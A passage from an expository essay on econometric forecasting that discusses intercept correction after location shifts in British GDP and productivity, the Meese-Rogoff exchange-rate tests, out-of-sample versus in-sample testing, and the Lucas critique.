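with θ = 2 and ρ = 0.5. If growth is away from its average, half of the gap should close by the next quarter. A model built this way is an equilibrium-correction model. More elaborate versions do the same for a long-run relation between variables, such as the ratio of consumer spending to income. Most of the large models that central banks and finance ministries use belong to this class.

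Suppose the average drops from 2 to −2 for four quarters and then returns to 2, with no noise, to keep the arithmetic clear. The forecaster uses the model that was correct before the recession and makes a new forecast every quarter.

| Quarter | True average | Actual growth | Model's forecast | Error | Corrected forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
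| 3 | −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −1.75 | 0.25 | −2 | −1.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | −1.875 | 2 |

At the end of the first quarter growth is 0. The model forecasts a rise to 1, halfway back to the old average, but growth falls to −1. In each of the next two quarters, the model again forecasts a rise and growth falls. Hendry (2004) notes in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-Correction Models* that forecasts after such a shift tend to move in the opposite direction to the data. The error each quarter is (1 − ρ)(θ\* − θ) = 0.5 × (−4) = −2, and it would remain −2 for as long as the new average lasted.

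The corrected forecasts come from adding the model's latest error to its next forecast, a practice called intercept correction. Forecasters have long done this by hand to put a model back on track. It gives the same result here as differencing the model, which means forecasting from changes in growth instead of from the gap between growth and its average:

$$x_{t-1} + \rho (x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}) = \underbrace{\theta + \rho(x_{t-1} - \theta)}_{\text{model's forecast}} + \underbrace{x_{t-1} - \theta - \rho(x_{t-2} - \theta)}_{\text{latest error}}$$

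θ no longer appears on the left-hand side, so the forecaster's wrong value for it doesn't matter. Clements and Hendry call methods like this robust forecasting devices. They cannot predict a shift, so in the first quarter the corrected forecast is as wrong as the uncorrected one. It is also wrong in the fifth quarter, when the old average returns and the original model is right again.

Robust devices also make forecasts noisier. The latest error contains last quarter's noise, and adding it to the new forecast doubles the error variance from σ² to 2σ² when nothing has shifted. So correction reduces the mean squared error only if the square of the bias is larger than σ². A forecaster can compromise by adding the average of the last four errors. This raises the variance to only 1.25σ², but in the example the bias would take four quarters to disappear. Martinez, Castle and Hendry (2022), in *Smooth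 robust multi-horizon forecasts*, find that this kind of smoothing keeps much of the benefit while adding less noise, especially for forecasts further ahead.

In Hendry and Mizon's simulations, differencing reduced the root mean squared error of forecasts made after a shift from 3.8 to 2.0, excluding the first forecast, which neither method could get right. When there was no shift, differencing raised the error from 0.87 to 1.0.

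### The GDP forecasts

For the actual recession, Hendry and Mizon fitted a model to British data from the second quarter of 1989 to the end of 2007. The model predicts annual growth as 1.2% plus 0.54 times the previous quarter's figure, with an allowance for one unusual quarter in 1990. This implies a long-run average of 2.6%. The model's residuals passed the usual tests. The differenced version predicts growth by adding half of the latest change in growth to the latest growth figure.

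On the data up to 2007, the original model had a standard error of 1.3 percentage points and the differenced model had one of 2.1. An econometrician choosing by fit would have picked the original, and a machine-learning researcher with a holdout sample from the steady years before 2008 would almost certainly have done the same. But over the first five quarters of 2008 and 2009, the differenced model's root mean squared error was about half the original's.

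In a larger comparison, Castle and colleagues estimated their models on data from 1958 to 2007 and forecast growth one quarter ahead from the start of 2008 to mid-2011. This gave 14 forecasts, or 13 for the models with several variables. The simplest model was an autoregression, which predicts growth from its past values. Its root mean squared error for annual growth was 1.65 percentage points, and intercept correction reduced this to 0.98, the lowest error of all 13 methods.

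They also used vector autoregressions, which predict each of several variables from the recent values of all of them. The variables here were growth, inflation and the interest rate. One version included indicators for shifts and outliers that a search algorithm had found in the earlier data. Castle and colleagues then repeated the exercise for British unemployment, estimating annual models on data from 1865 to 2008 and forecasting 2009 to 2014.

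| Method | GDP growth: average error | GDP growth: root mean squared error | Unemployment: average error | Unemployment: root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | −1.21 | 2.04 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| The same, differenced | −0.02 | 1.14 | −0.24 | 1.10 |
| Vector autoregression with past shifts | −1.95 | 2.62 | −0.09 | 0.79 |
| The same, differenced | −0.10 | 1.19 | −0.19 | 1.13 |
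| No change | −0.11 | 1.61 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Average of all methods | −0.44 | 1.16 | −0.16 | 1.00 |

All figures are in percentage points, and an error is the outcome minus the forecast. For GDP, the model with the most careful description of past shifts gave the worst forecasts, and growth was on average almost two points lower than it predicted. Differencing this model without changing its estimated coefficients removed nearly all of the bias and more than halved the error.

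The benchmark forecast of no change had little bias but did badly because it was always a quarter behind. The square of the autoregression's average error, or bias, accounts for just under half of its mean squared error. The rest comes from variation in its errors over the period, as one would expect when growth collapses and then recovers.

These forecasts used information that the Bank of England did not have in 2008. Castle and colleagues used GDP figures as published in July 2011, after several rounds of revision, and assumed that the forecaster always knew the previous quarter's growth. They did this to separate the effect of the recession from changes in the way statisticians measure GDP. But a real forecaster who corrects for the latest forecast error may be correcting for a mistake in the first estimate of GDP.

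### Why unemployment was easy

For unemployment the ranking is reversed. Differencing made the forecasts worse, raising the root mean squared error by 22% for one vector autoregression and 43% for the other. (Doubling the variance, as in the theory for a process that has not shifted, would raise it by 41%.)

Unemployment was surprisingly easy to forecast, given how far output had just fallen. When GDP fell by 2% in 1991 and 1992, unemployment rose from 7% to 10%. After the 6% fall in 2008 and 2009, it rose only from 5.5% to 8%. A model based on the past relation between unemployment and GDP growth predicted a much larger rise. Castle and colleagues' models instead used the gap between the real interest rate and the growth rate, which unemployment had followed fairly steadily for 150 years. In 2009 the Bank of England cut its interest rate to 0.5% and bought bonds to lower long-term rates.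 Interest rates therefore fell along with growth, and the gap between them changed little.

Castle and colleagues take this contrast as support for their theory, since models failed where there was a location shift and succeeded where there was none. The support is fairly weak, because they concluded that unemployment had not shifted by looking at the same six years they used to test the forecasts, and nobody in 2008 could have used the theory to tell which series would shift. Two earlier periods, 1944–49 and 1975–80, add a little support, because average unemployment did shift then and robust devices gave the best forecasts.

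### A shift that lasted

GDP growth recovered within a couple of years, but growth in productivity (output per hour worked) did not return to its old rate. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the British government's official forecasts since 2010, repeatedly expected it to. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, compare the OBR's productivity forecasts with those of a robust device that averages over the previous two years. On data up to early 2020, the robust forecasts were substantially better from about five quarters ahead. When they extended the comparison through the pandemic to 2025, the two sets of forecasts were similarly accurate up to about ten quarters ahead, and the OBR's were increasingly worse beyond that.

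The small recession above suggests why distant forecasts are the least accurate. At the end of the second quarter, with growth at −1, the model's forecasts for the next three quarters are 0.5, 1.25 and 1.625, which move closer to an outdated average the further ahead they go. But the OBR's forecasts also contain a good deal of human judgement, so the model isn't responsible for all of their error. The OBR admitted in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity*, from March 2025, that its successive forecasts of trend productivity had been too optimistic. It had been lowering them in steps for years, with the largest cut in November 2017, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters*. In November 2025 it lowered them again, to 0.7% growth in 2026 and 1.0% in 2030, as Moore reported in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*. Even these lower forecasts rise every year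 or two towards something like past growth.

### The minister and the best forecast

In their 1999 paper, Hendry and Mizon argue that a government should not use a differenced model to choose its policies just because that model forecasts best. They imagine a finance minister whose best available forecast comes from a statistical rule with no policy variables, for instance that growth next quarter will be the same as growth this quarter. After seeing the forecast, she decides that the country needs a major change of policy and carries it out. The forecast does not change, because the rule does not depend on what she does. Nobody would believe such a forecast, even though the method that produced it was assumed to be the most accurate.

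They solve this by adding an econometric model's estimate of the effect of the minister's policy to the statistical forecast. The statistical rule forecasts well after an unknown shift has already happened, and the econometric model can estimate the effect of a known policy change even if its forecasts are poor.

The equation for *y* shows why a model that forecasts poorly can still be useful for policy advice. If the government controls *z*, and *z* causes *y*, then raising *z* by one unit changes *y* by β. A shift in θ ruins the forecasts without changing β. If β changes from 1 to −1, every policy that relies on the old estimate pushes *y* in the wrong direction, but a forecaster who checks only for bias would miss the change because the average forecast error stays at zero.

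Hendry and Mizon give a more practical example, a model of taxes and benefits. Such a model may correctly calculate how much revenue a higher tax rate would bring in but predict next year's total revenue poorly because it cannot forecast inflation or consumer spending. They also list flaws that would make a policy model invalid, all of them different from failing to forecast: it has the causes wrong, the link between policy and outcome depends on something else that may change, or the policy itself alters the parameters.

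Hendry and Mizon tested the combined forecast on British consumer spending in the mid-1970s, just after the first oil crisis. An econometric model that included income but not inflation failed its forecast test, while the rule that annual spending growth would stay the same did not. They then generated artificial data in which a tax cut raised incomes by 2.5%. Over the first four quarters, the rule's average error rose from 0.36% on the real data to 2.27% on the artificial data. Adding the econometric model's estimate of the tax cut's effect brought it to −0.10%. Over eight quarters, adding the estimate did not help, and the average error went from 1.48% to −1.61%. The test was also favourable to the combination, because the econometric model responds to income in nearly the same way as the model that generated the artificial data. Hendry and Mizon regard the result as proof that the combination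 can work, but say they have no criteria yet for when it will.

### Can a shift excuse any model?

Blaming a shift is convenient for anyone whose model has failed. In 2012 Hendry and Mizon concluded that neither success nor failure in forecasting reliably shows whether a model is true. *Evaluating a Model by Forecast Performance* applies the same reasoning to success, and criticises three economists who had taken their model's good forecasts as support for a theory of wages. But if forecasts can never count for or against a model, econometricians have protected themselves from the only test that outsiders can easily follow.

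*Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2016) defends the argument with the example of Apollo 13. An oxygen tank exploded on the way to the moon, so NASA's forecast of the landing time was badly wrong, but nobody concluded that Newton's laws were false. The paper contrasts this with clocks on satellites. Newtonian physics predicts that they will agree with clocks on the ground, but they drift apart, and this failed forecast does count against the theory.

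The comparison is less flattering to economics than they intend. NASA had evidence of the explosion independent of the forecast error, and it used the same laws of motion to bring the crew home. An economist who blames a shift for a forecast error should likewise be able to offer independent evidence of the shift and evidence that the rest of the model still works.

Testing the model on several holdout periods from before the supposed shift can help distinguish overfitting from a shift in the average. An overfitted model will predict less accurately than its fit suggests in all of these periods, while a sound model will do so only after the shift. The sound model's errors after that date should also mostly have the same sign, and a single correction to the average should remove most of them without any change to the slopes.

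For GDP in 2008, the date of the shift is clear, and the world financial crisis is ample independent evidence of it. The evidence that the slopes did not change is much thinner. If they did not, a corrected model should beat a robust device that has no estimated slopes. Castle and colleagues included such a device, which adds all of the latest change in growth to the latest growth figure. Its root mean squared error was 1.16, against 1.14 for the differenced vector autoregression and 0.98 for the corrected autoregression. With 14 quarters of data, the gap between 1.16 and 1.14 means nothing, and the gap between 1.16 and 0.98 is only weak evidence that the slopes stayed the same.

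Even when a correction works, the model may be at fault. The consumption model of the 1970s seemed to have been hit by a shift when people started to save more of their income. When Hendry and Mizon added inflation to the model, it passed the forecast test for the same quarters. The average had moved because inflation had risen, and the smaller model had left inflation out. Castle and colleagues accept in their survey that forecast failure always involves misspecification of some kind, since a model that still matched the process after the change would not fail. A forecast can therefore fail because of both a shift and a bad model, and it is more useful to ask whether anybody could have known what to include.

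Given enough data, statistical tests can locate past shifts without anyone having to guess when they happened. Step-indicator saturation creates a variable for every possible date, which switches between 0 and 1 on that date, and keeps the ones that significantly improve the fit. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2023), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, also multiply the chosen steps by the previous value of the variable being modelled. This separates a direct shift in the average from one caused by a changed slope, as in the simulation where the average fell from 50 to 17. These tests need data from after the change, and Hendry and Mizon show that different combinations of parameter changes can produce nearly identical paths. Economists may therefore not be able to tell which one occurred until long afterwards.

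Castle, Hendry and Martinez test whether a model is safe to use for policy without waiting for it to fail. They look for past shifts in the policy variable, such as the interest rate, and add the dates of those shifts to the equation for the outcome, such as inflation. If the effect of interest rates on inflation stays the same when policy changes, the dates should not help explain inflation. If they do help, the model is unsafe for judging the next change of policy, however well it has forecast so far.

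Even on their account, a shift in the average is only a limited excuse for a bad forecast. They count failing to foresee one among the mistakes that should lead people to reject the forecasting model, the story told alongside the forecast, and the policy based on it. A shift also doesn't excuse slow reactions for long. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, attribute part of the Bank's failure to unpredictable shocks and part to its delay in responding, since a run of growing errors in the same direction already contained the information it needed.

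## Exchange rates: what a failed forecast test shows

A forecast of no change did badly for British output in 2008 because it was always a quarter behind. For exchange rates, the same rule has been hard to beat. After the major currencies began to float against the dollar in March 1973, economists built structural models of exchange rates, and by the end of the decade several of these fitted the data reasonably well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of them on months outside the estimation sample. None did reliably better than a forecast that the rate in a month or a year would equal today's.

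### The contest with "no change"

All three models are versions of one equation for *s*, the logarithm of the dollar price of a foreign currency:

$$s = a_0 + a_1(m - m^*) + a_2(y - y^*) + a_3(r - r^*) + a_4(\pi - \pi^*) + a_5 TB + a_6 TB^* + u$$

Here *m* is the log of the money supply, *y* the log of real income, *r* the short-term interest rate, π expected long-run inflation and *TB* the cumulated trade balance. Asterisks mark the foreign country, and *u* is the error. In all three models *a*₁ equals 1, so a 1% larger supply of dollars raises the dollar price of a German mark by 1%, other things being equal. In the simplest model, prices adjust at once, and expected inflation and the trade balances do not appear. In the second, prices adjust slowly, which brings in expected inflation. The third adds the trade balances.

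Meese and Rogoff applied the models to the dollar's rate against the mark, the yen and the pound, and against a trade-weighted average of ten currencies. Their monthly data ran from March 1973 to June 1981. They estimated each model on the data up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Then they added December's data, estimated the models again and made new forecasts, repeating this month by month to the end of the data.

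Meese and Rogoff ran a backtest, but deliberately gave the equation information that a real forecaster would not have had. To forecast the following June's exchange rate, for example, they used that June's actual money supply, income and interest rates.

That concession makes the result much harder to explain away. If a model forecasts the exchange rate badly only because somebody forecast the money supply badly, the equation itself may still be right. With the actual values supplied, this defence is gone, and what remains is a test of whether the estimated relation holds in new months. (Strictly, then, it is a test of fit out of sample and not of forecasting, a distinction that matters later.)

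The table gives root mean squared errors, roughly in per cent, for one variant of the models, which uses price levels instead of money supplies and incomes.

| Dollar against | Months ahead | No change | Flexible prices | Slow prices | Slow prices and trade balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
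| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Ten currencies | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| Ten currencies | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The best result for any model here is a tie with "no change", for the yen at one month. The standard versions, which include money supplies, were also less accurate than "no change", as were a vector autoregression and a range of methods that used only the exchange rate's own past. A few variants were more accurate in some cases. For example, the slow-price model predicted the yen against the mark a year ahead with an error of 16.0%, compared with 19.4% for "no change". But no variant was consistently more accurate, and "no change" was not a good forecast either, with an error of 18% for the yen after a year.

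This failure looks different from the one in Britain. After a location shift, errors cluster on one side of zero, but these models' average errors were generally small compared with the typical size of a miss. This is partly because Meese and Rogoff allowed for errors that persist from month to month. That allowance carries part of the latest error into the next forecast, much as an intercept correction does, and without it the models' forecasts were systematically off. So shifting averages may well have been part of the problem, but correcting for them was not enough to beat the benchmark.

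The two standards of validation also conflicted slightly. Interest rates and money supplies both influence the exchange rate and respond to it, which biases ordinary estimates of the coefficients. Meese and Rogoff therefore relied mainly on instrumental variables, a technique designed to remove this bias. A simpler method that did not correct for the bias often forecast slightly better, although its coefficients more often had the wrong sign.

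### A correct model can imply a random walk

A random walk is a series whose next change nobody can predict from the past, so that "no change" is the best forecast of it. In 2005 Charles Engel and Kenneth West gave a reason why an exchange rate might behave almost like this even if a standard model of it were correct. An exchange rate, like a share price, depends partly on what people expect it to be later. Write *x* for the fundamentals (money, income and so on) and *b* for a number between 0 and 1, the discount factor:

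$$s_t = (1-b)\,x_t + b\,E_t s_{t+1}$$

Here *E*ₜ means the expectation formed in month *t*. Replacing the expected exchange rate by its own formula, again and again, gives

$$s_t = (1-b)\left(x_t + b\,E_t x_{t+1} + b^2 E_t x_{t+2} + \dots\right)$$

When *b* is close to 1, fundamentals years ahead count for nearly as much as today's.

Suppose that growth in the fundamentals is partly predictable, because a share φ of this month's growth carries over to the next:

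$$\Delta x_t = \phi\,\Delta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Solving the two equations together gives the change in the exchange rate:

$$\Delta s_t = \frac{\phi(1-b)\,\Delta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t}{1 - b\phi}$$

The first term in the numerator is predictable and the second is news. With φ = 0.5, a forecaster can predict 25% of the variance of monthly changes if *b* is 0, 7.7% if it is 0.5, 0.3% if it is 0.9 and about 0.01% if it is 0.98. People know that growth will carry over, so today's exchange rate already includes it. The model in this example is exactly true, but a lifetime of monthly data would not be enough to show that it forecasts better than "no change".

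The result holds only if shocks to fundamentals have permanent effects and the discount factor is very close to 1. Kano argues in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals* that, in a standard two-country model, a discount factor of 1 implies joint movements of exchange rates and fundamentals that do not match the data.

Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, objects more directly to using the result to defend the models of the 1970s. He accepts that discounting may explain why fundamentals are so little use for forecasting, but points out that it does not explain a bad fit when the model is given the fundamentals' actual values. The example supports this, because anyone who knows Δ*x* for this month and last month can work out the news ε and then calculate the exchange rate without error, whatever *b* is.

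The defence can be repaired, at a price. In the version of the model that economists usually test, the interest rate differential captures expectations:

$$s = x + \frac{b}{1-b}\,(r - r^* + \rho)$$

Here ρ is an unobserved risk premium, the extra return investors require for holding one currency instead of the other. With *b* at 0.98 the fraction is 49, so a rise of a tenth of a percentage point in ρ moves the exchange rate by about 5%. Unmeasured changes in the premium could easily affect the exchange rate more than everything else in the equation. *Accounting for Exchange Rate Variability in Present-Value Models* therefore allows for both discounting and unobserved variables that nearly follow random walks. But a model that leaves out the main influence on exchange rates is badly misspecified in practice, even if its theory is sound.

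Economists can also test whether exchange rates help predict fundamentals, as they should if Engel and West are right that exchange rates reflect expected fundamentals. Rogoff welcomes this idea but wonders why the link, if strong, does not show up more clearly in tests of fit.

### The handicap of estimating zeros

The no-change rule has no coefficients, so it has no estimation error. If all 10 true coefficients are zero in the earlier model with 50 observations, the model's expected squared error on new outcomes (with the same inputs) is 1.2, while the error from predicting zero is 1. The larger model is still correct, because it allows all its coefficients to be zero, but least squares never estimates them as exactly zero. A comparison of raw accuracy therefore favors the no-change rule, which makes it a biased test of whether the variables have any predictive value.

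Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007. Let *y* be the actual change in the exchange rate and *ŷ* the change that the model predicts. The squared errors are *y*² for the benchmark and, for the model,

$$(y - \hat{y})^2 = y^2 - 2y\hat{y} + \hat{y}^2$$

If the model's predictions are worthless, *yŷ* is zero on average, and the model's mean squared error exceeds the benchmark's by the average of *ŷ*². Clark and West subtract that amount from the model's error before comparing the two. In the example, this lowers the model's error from 1.2 to 1.0, equal to the benchmark's. The remaining difference is the average of 2*yŷ*, which is positive if the exchange rate tends to rise when the model predicts a rise and fall when it predicts a fall.

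A model can pass this test and still forecast worse than the benchmark. In the earlier example, the variable had a true coefficient of 0.1, estimated from 50 observations. Including it gives an expected squared error of 1.02, and leaving it out gives 1.01. The test subtracts the model's average squared prediction, 0.03, from its error, so the corrected error is 0.99, below the benchmark's 1.01. With enough forecasts, a researcher who keeps re-estimating the model on 50 observations will correctly conclude that the variable matters, even though the model forecasts slightly worse than always predicting zero.

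Rogoff noticed this pattern in actual results, where some exchange-rate models had larger errors than the random walk but still got significant results on Clark and West's test. He wondered whether the correction might sometimes be too large. It might be, but the pattern isn't evidence of a mistake, because a model can capture a real relation and still forecast less accurately than the random walk.

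In a companion paper, Meese and Rogoff tested whether estimation error could explain the original failure. They replaced the estimated coefficients with a wide range of values taken from theory and from studies of money demand, and estimated only the intercept. The models still did not beat a forecast of "no change" at horizons under a year. They did seem to beat it at horizons over two years, which suggests that the theories contain some truth about where exchange rates eventually settle.

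### What a backtest throws away

Many economists concluded from this episode that evidence from a full sample does not count until a backtest confirms it, and they have applied this rule elsewhere, for example to predictors of stock returns. Inoue and Kilian (2002) argue in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* that the rule is mistaken. They distinguish a test's size, how often it finds a relation that does not exist, from its power, how often it finds one that does. Overfitting does not inflate the size of an ordinary in-sample test, because the threshold for significance already allows for the number of coefficients. So if the in-sample test and the backtest both have the right size, a researcher should choose the more powerful one.

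In their calculations, the ordinary one-sided *t*-test, which uses all the data, had more power than every out-of-sample test they tried, at every setting. Part of its advantage is that it can use the sign that theory predicts, which the out-of-sample tests ignore. They conclude that economists may have wrongly rejected many forecasting models, and mention the exchange-rate literature in particular.

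Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, show where the power goes. The Wald statistic for a single coefficient is the square of its *t*-statistic. Suppose that a researcher adds *q* variables to a benchmark model and runs a backtest that starts after a share ρ of the data, re-estimating every period. If the errors have constant variance, the backtest's total gain in squared error, divided by that variance, is in large samples

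$$W_{\text{full sample}} - W_{\text{first part}} + q \ln \rho$$

A backtest thus takes the full-sample evidence and subtracts the evidence from the first part. Suppose a variable has a *t*-statistic of 3 in the full sample, strong evidence by the usual standard, and the backtest starts halfway through. If the *t*-statistic was already 2.7 by then, the backtest statistic is 9 − 7.3 − 0.7 = 1.0, below the 5% threshold of about 1.6. If it was only 1, the backtest statistic is 7.3, and the variable passes easily. The total evidence is the same in both cases, but in the first, most of it came before the backtest started and so was subtracted. Starting a backtest three quarters of the way through the data instead of one quarter loses as much power as discarding about 42% of the sample.

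If the relation never changes, this is pure waste. But a forecaster who suspects that it may have changed has good reason to prefer the variable with the stronger recent record. Inoue and Kilian see an advantage in the in-sample *F*-test's ability to detect a relation that held for only part of the sample. This ability is useful to an economist asking whether money ever affected the exchange rate, but it is a drawback for somebody who has to forecast next month if the relation held only in the 1970s.

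### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

Meese and Rogoff had no satisfactory way to test whether a difference in accuracy was more than luck. They could manage without one because the random walk almost always had the smallest error, so no rival could be significantly better. In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a general test. It calculates the difference between the two forecasts' losses, such as squared errors, in each period and tests whether the average difference is zero.

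*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) illustrates the Diebold-Mariano test with two forecasts of American inflation, one from a survey and one from bond prices, with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. If there are 100 independent monthly differences in squared error, with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference of 0.12 has a standard error of 0.1. The test statistic is then 1.2, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test requires only that the differences behave like a stationary process. It can therefore be used without knowing how the forecasts were made, which is useful when they come from a survey or a bank's private model.

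Diebold objects that economists used a test meant for comparing forecasts to compare models. A researcher who has the models can estimate them on all the data. The *F*-test on the full sample is the most powerful test available if one model is a special case of the other, the larger model is true, and the relation is linear with normal errors. To choose among many models, the researcher can apply Akaike's criterion or BIC, which also use all the data. A backtest discards data and takes more work, and a researcher can pick a start date that makes a model look good. Diebold would keep backtests mainly for learning when a model forecast well and when it did not, for example whether it did so in recessions, and then only with the figures available at the time.

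This argument is correct given its assumptions, but one of them is that the process stays the same, and in Britain it changed in 2008. Diebold mentions structural change only in a footnote, as a problem that recent work has begun to tackle.

### Counting the models that were tried

There is another weakness in the case for full-sample tests, and Inoue and Kilian state it themselves. The thresholds for significance assume that the researcher tried one model. If she tried many and reported the best, she needs a higher threshold, and the same applies if several researchers tried one model each and journals printed only the significant results. With the right thresholds, both kinds of test are reliable again, and the *t*-test still has more power. (For the two-sided *F*-test the ranking becomes unclear.)

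It is hard to know how many models people tried. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Comment* (2015), a reply to Diebold, calculate what happens if nobody adjusts the significance threshold for that number. With 50 observations and a pool of unrelated variables, none of which has any effect, testing 25 of them one at a time gives a better than 70% chance of finding one that looks significant at the 5% level. The same improvement in accuracy is much less likely to occur by luck on new data, because the old sample must produce a false effect and the new one must happen to agree with it. For one useless variable, the probability falls from 5% to about 0.6%.

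The gap widens with larger models. A single four-variable model has a 5% chance of beating the benchmark by the required margin in sample. To have the same chance out of sample, a researcher has to try all 4,845 combinations of four variables from a pool of 20.

This is a good reason to trust a successful backtest more than a good fit, but it has limits. The protection exists because estimation error handicaps larger models, so Hansen and Timmermann note that the argument is weaker for anyone who applies Clark and West's correction for this handicap. Choosing the start of the backtest after seeing the results can raise the rate of false findings from 5% to more than 20%. A researcher whose model fails can also change it and run the backtest again.

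In his 2012 paper, Diebold says the idea that backtests are good insurance against overfitting is largely false. In the later version that Hansen and Timmermann quote, he allows that backtests may be harder to trick in finite samples. They do seem to offer a kind of insurance. If the researcher can list every model that anyone tried, the adjusted full-sample test is better, because it has the right size and wastes less data. But hardly anyone in published economics can make that list, so a backtest is often worth the loss of power.

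Data that arrive after publication give better protection than either method, since nobody can have searched through them. The 1983 finding held up well on such data. Rogoff wrote 25 years later that its robustness surprised him, because he and Meese had worked with less than ten years of data and he had expected the models to improve as more accumulated.

### The dollar since 1999

Rogoff himself points to some exceptions, the Australian, New Zealand and Canadian dollars, which follow the world prices of the commodities those countries export. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell also list studies in which models based on the Taylor rule, a formula for how central banks set interest rates, predicted exchange rates out of sample better than a random walk did.

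In *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, Engel and Wu (2024) make the boldest claim of improvement. Their model explains monthly changes in the dollar using real interest rates and expected inflation at home and abroad, the American trade balance, and measures of global risk and of demand for safe, easily sold assets. From 1999 to 2023, its R-squared was between 25% and 30% for the euro, the pound, the Swedish and Norwegian currencies and the New Zealand dollar, and around 40% for the Canadian and Australian dollars. They also repeated the 1983 exercise, estimating the model on a 20-year window of data that moved forward one month at a time. Clark and West's test did not reject the random walk in the early periods but strongly rejected it in the later ones.

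In the 20-year samples that begin in the 1970s, the model fits badly in sample too. Its coefficients are mostly insignificant, some have the wrong sign, and *F*-tests do not reject the hypothesis that all the variables are useless. If the models of that era had been sound and the backtests had merely lacked power, one would expect the more powerful in-sample tests to have detected a relationship. The good fits reported in the 1970s may have been partly coincidental, because those equations explained the level of the exchange rate, and two slowly drifting series can match closely by chance. Engel and Wu use monthly changes to avoid this problem.

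Their explanation is that monetary policy changed. When people believe in a central bank's inflation target, news of higher inflation strengthens the currency, because traders expect the bank to raise interest rates by more than the rise in inflation. Before central banks behaved this way, expectations could become self-fulfilling, and the exchange rate could move for reasons largely unrelated to fundamentals. The estimated dates of the policy changes match the timing of the model's improvement fairly closely. Currencies have also reacted increasingly strongly to unexpected inflation since 1997, when the necessary surveys outside the United States begin.

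This is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance. Like the 1983 test, it uses the actual values of the explanatory variables, so nobody could have traded on its predictions. Some of those variables are market prices, which react to the same news as the exchange rate within minutes. Researchers began using the risk measures because studies since 2000 had found that they moved with the dollar, so the variables were chosen with knowledge of the data now used to test the model. A model can also pass Clark and West's test without having smaller errors than the random walk.

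Engel and Wu treat the yen and the Swiss franc separately because their standard model works less well for them. Japan and Switzerland both went through long periods of falling prices and intervened heavily in currency markets, and investors buy both currencies in a crisis. If the explanation is right, the coefficients in an exchange-rate equation depend on how central banks behave and whether people believe them. A holdout sample from 1999 to 2023 cannot show how the model would perform if people stopped believing central banks.

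## School subsidies in Mexico: testing a model on a policy it has not seen

An equation that depends on what people believe about the central bank can pass every test until the bank changes its policy. In 1976 Robert Lucas turned this problem into a general argument against econometric policy advice, now known as the Lucas critique. People decide how much to produce, spend or save partly based on what they expect the government to do, so a rule that describes their decisions under one policy may not describe them under another. *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (Hendry, 2000) quotes and disputes Lucas's conclusion that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

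Suppose that firms produce more than usual when prices rise faster than they expected:

$$y = 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here *y* is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. For many years inflation varies randomly around 2%, and everybody expects 2%. An economist who regresses output on inflation gets *y* = −1 + 0.5π, which would also do well in a holdout sample from the same years. The equation predicts that inflation of 6% will raise output to 2% above normal. But if the government adopts 6% as its policy, people come to expect 6%, and output stays normal. The forecast is then two points too high every year, although firms respond to surprises as they did before.

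### Fisher's relation in 1933

In 1923, the economist Irving Fisher published an early model that used a weighted average of recent inflation to explain a rough measure of output. Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib in 2023, extended the comparison to 1935. The fit was very close from 1915 to 1922 and still fairly good for the next ten years, so the model passed a long test on new data. It broke down completely after the federal government ordered a 20% across-the-board wage increase in July 1933. The increase made prices and output move in opposite directions.

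The wage order could have this effect without changing anybody's expectations, so this is not quite the failure that Lucas described. The order raised firms' costs directly, whereas Fisher's relation suits a period in which changes in demand push prices and output the same way. Sumner concludes that economists should replace the relation with separate accounts of supply and demand, which allow for movements in either direction. He also concludes that a failed test can show how to improve a model. That seems right, but Sumner found the explanation by looking at the failure, so the same episode can't also be used to test the improved model.

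### Hendry's reply

Hendry's main objection is that when forecasts fail, it is usually because an average has shifted, as in Britain in 2008. Changes in how people react to one another's decisions, or to policy, often do the forecasts little harm. To show how hard such changes can be to detect, Hendry simulated two variables, each of which depended on the previous values of both. Halfway through 120 periods, three of the four coefficients changed sign, but the averages stayed the same. Statistical tests designed for a known break date detected the change less than a quarter of the time.

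The two explanations can overlap. In the inflation example, people's changed expectations cause an error of −2 every year, which looks exactly like any other location shift. Hendry accepts that changed reactions might cause failures indirectly, through such a shift. Suppose instead that the central bank lets 80% of any deviation from 2% inflation carry over to the next year. People will take that into account, and the coefficient on last year's inflation in the output equation will go from 0 to −0.4. This change would be much harder to see because average inflation and average output stay the same.

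Hendry also questions whether people's forecasting rules depend on policy as much as Lucas assumed. When the economy shifts unpredictably, nobody can know how every piece of information bears on the future, so a sensible person might simply expect last year's inflation to continue. Output would then depend on the change in inflation:

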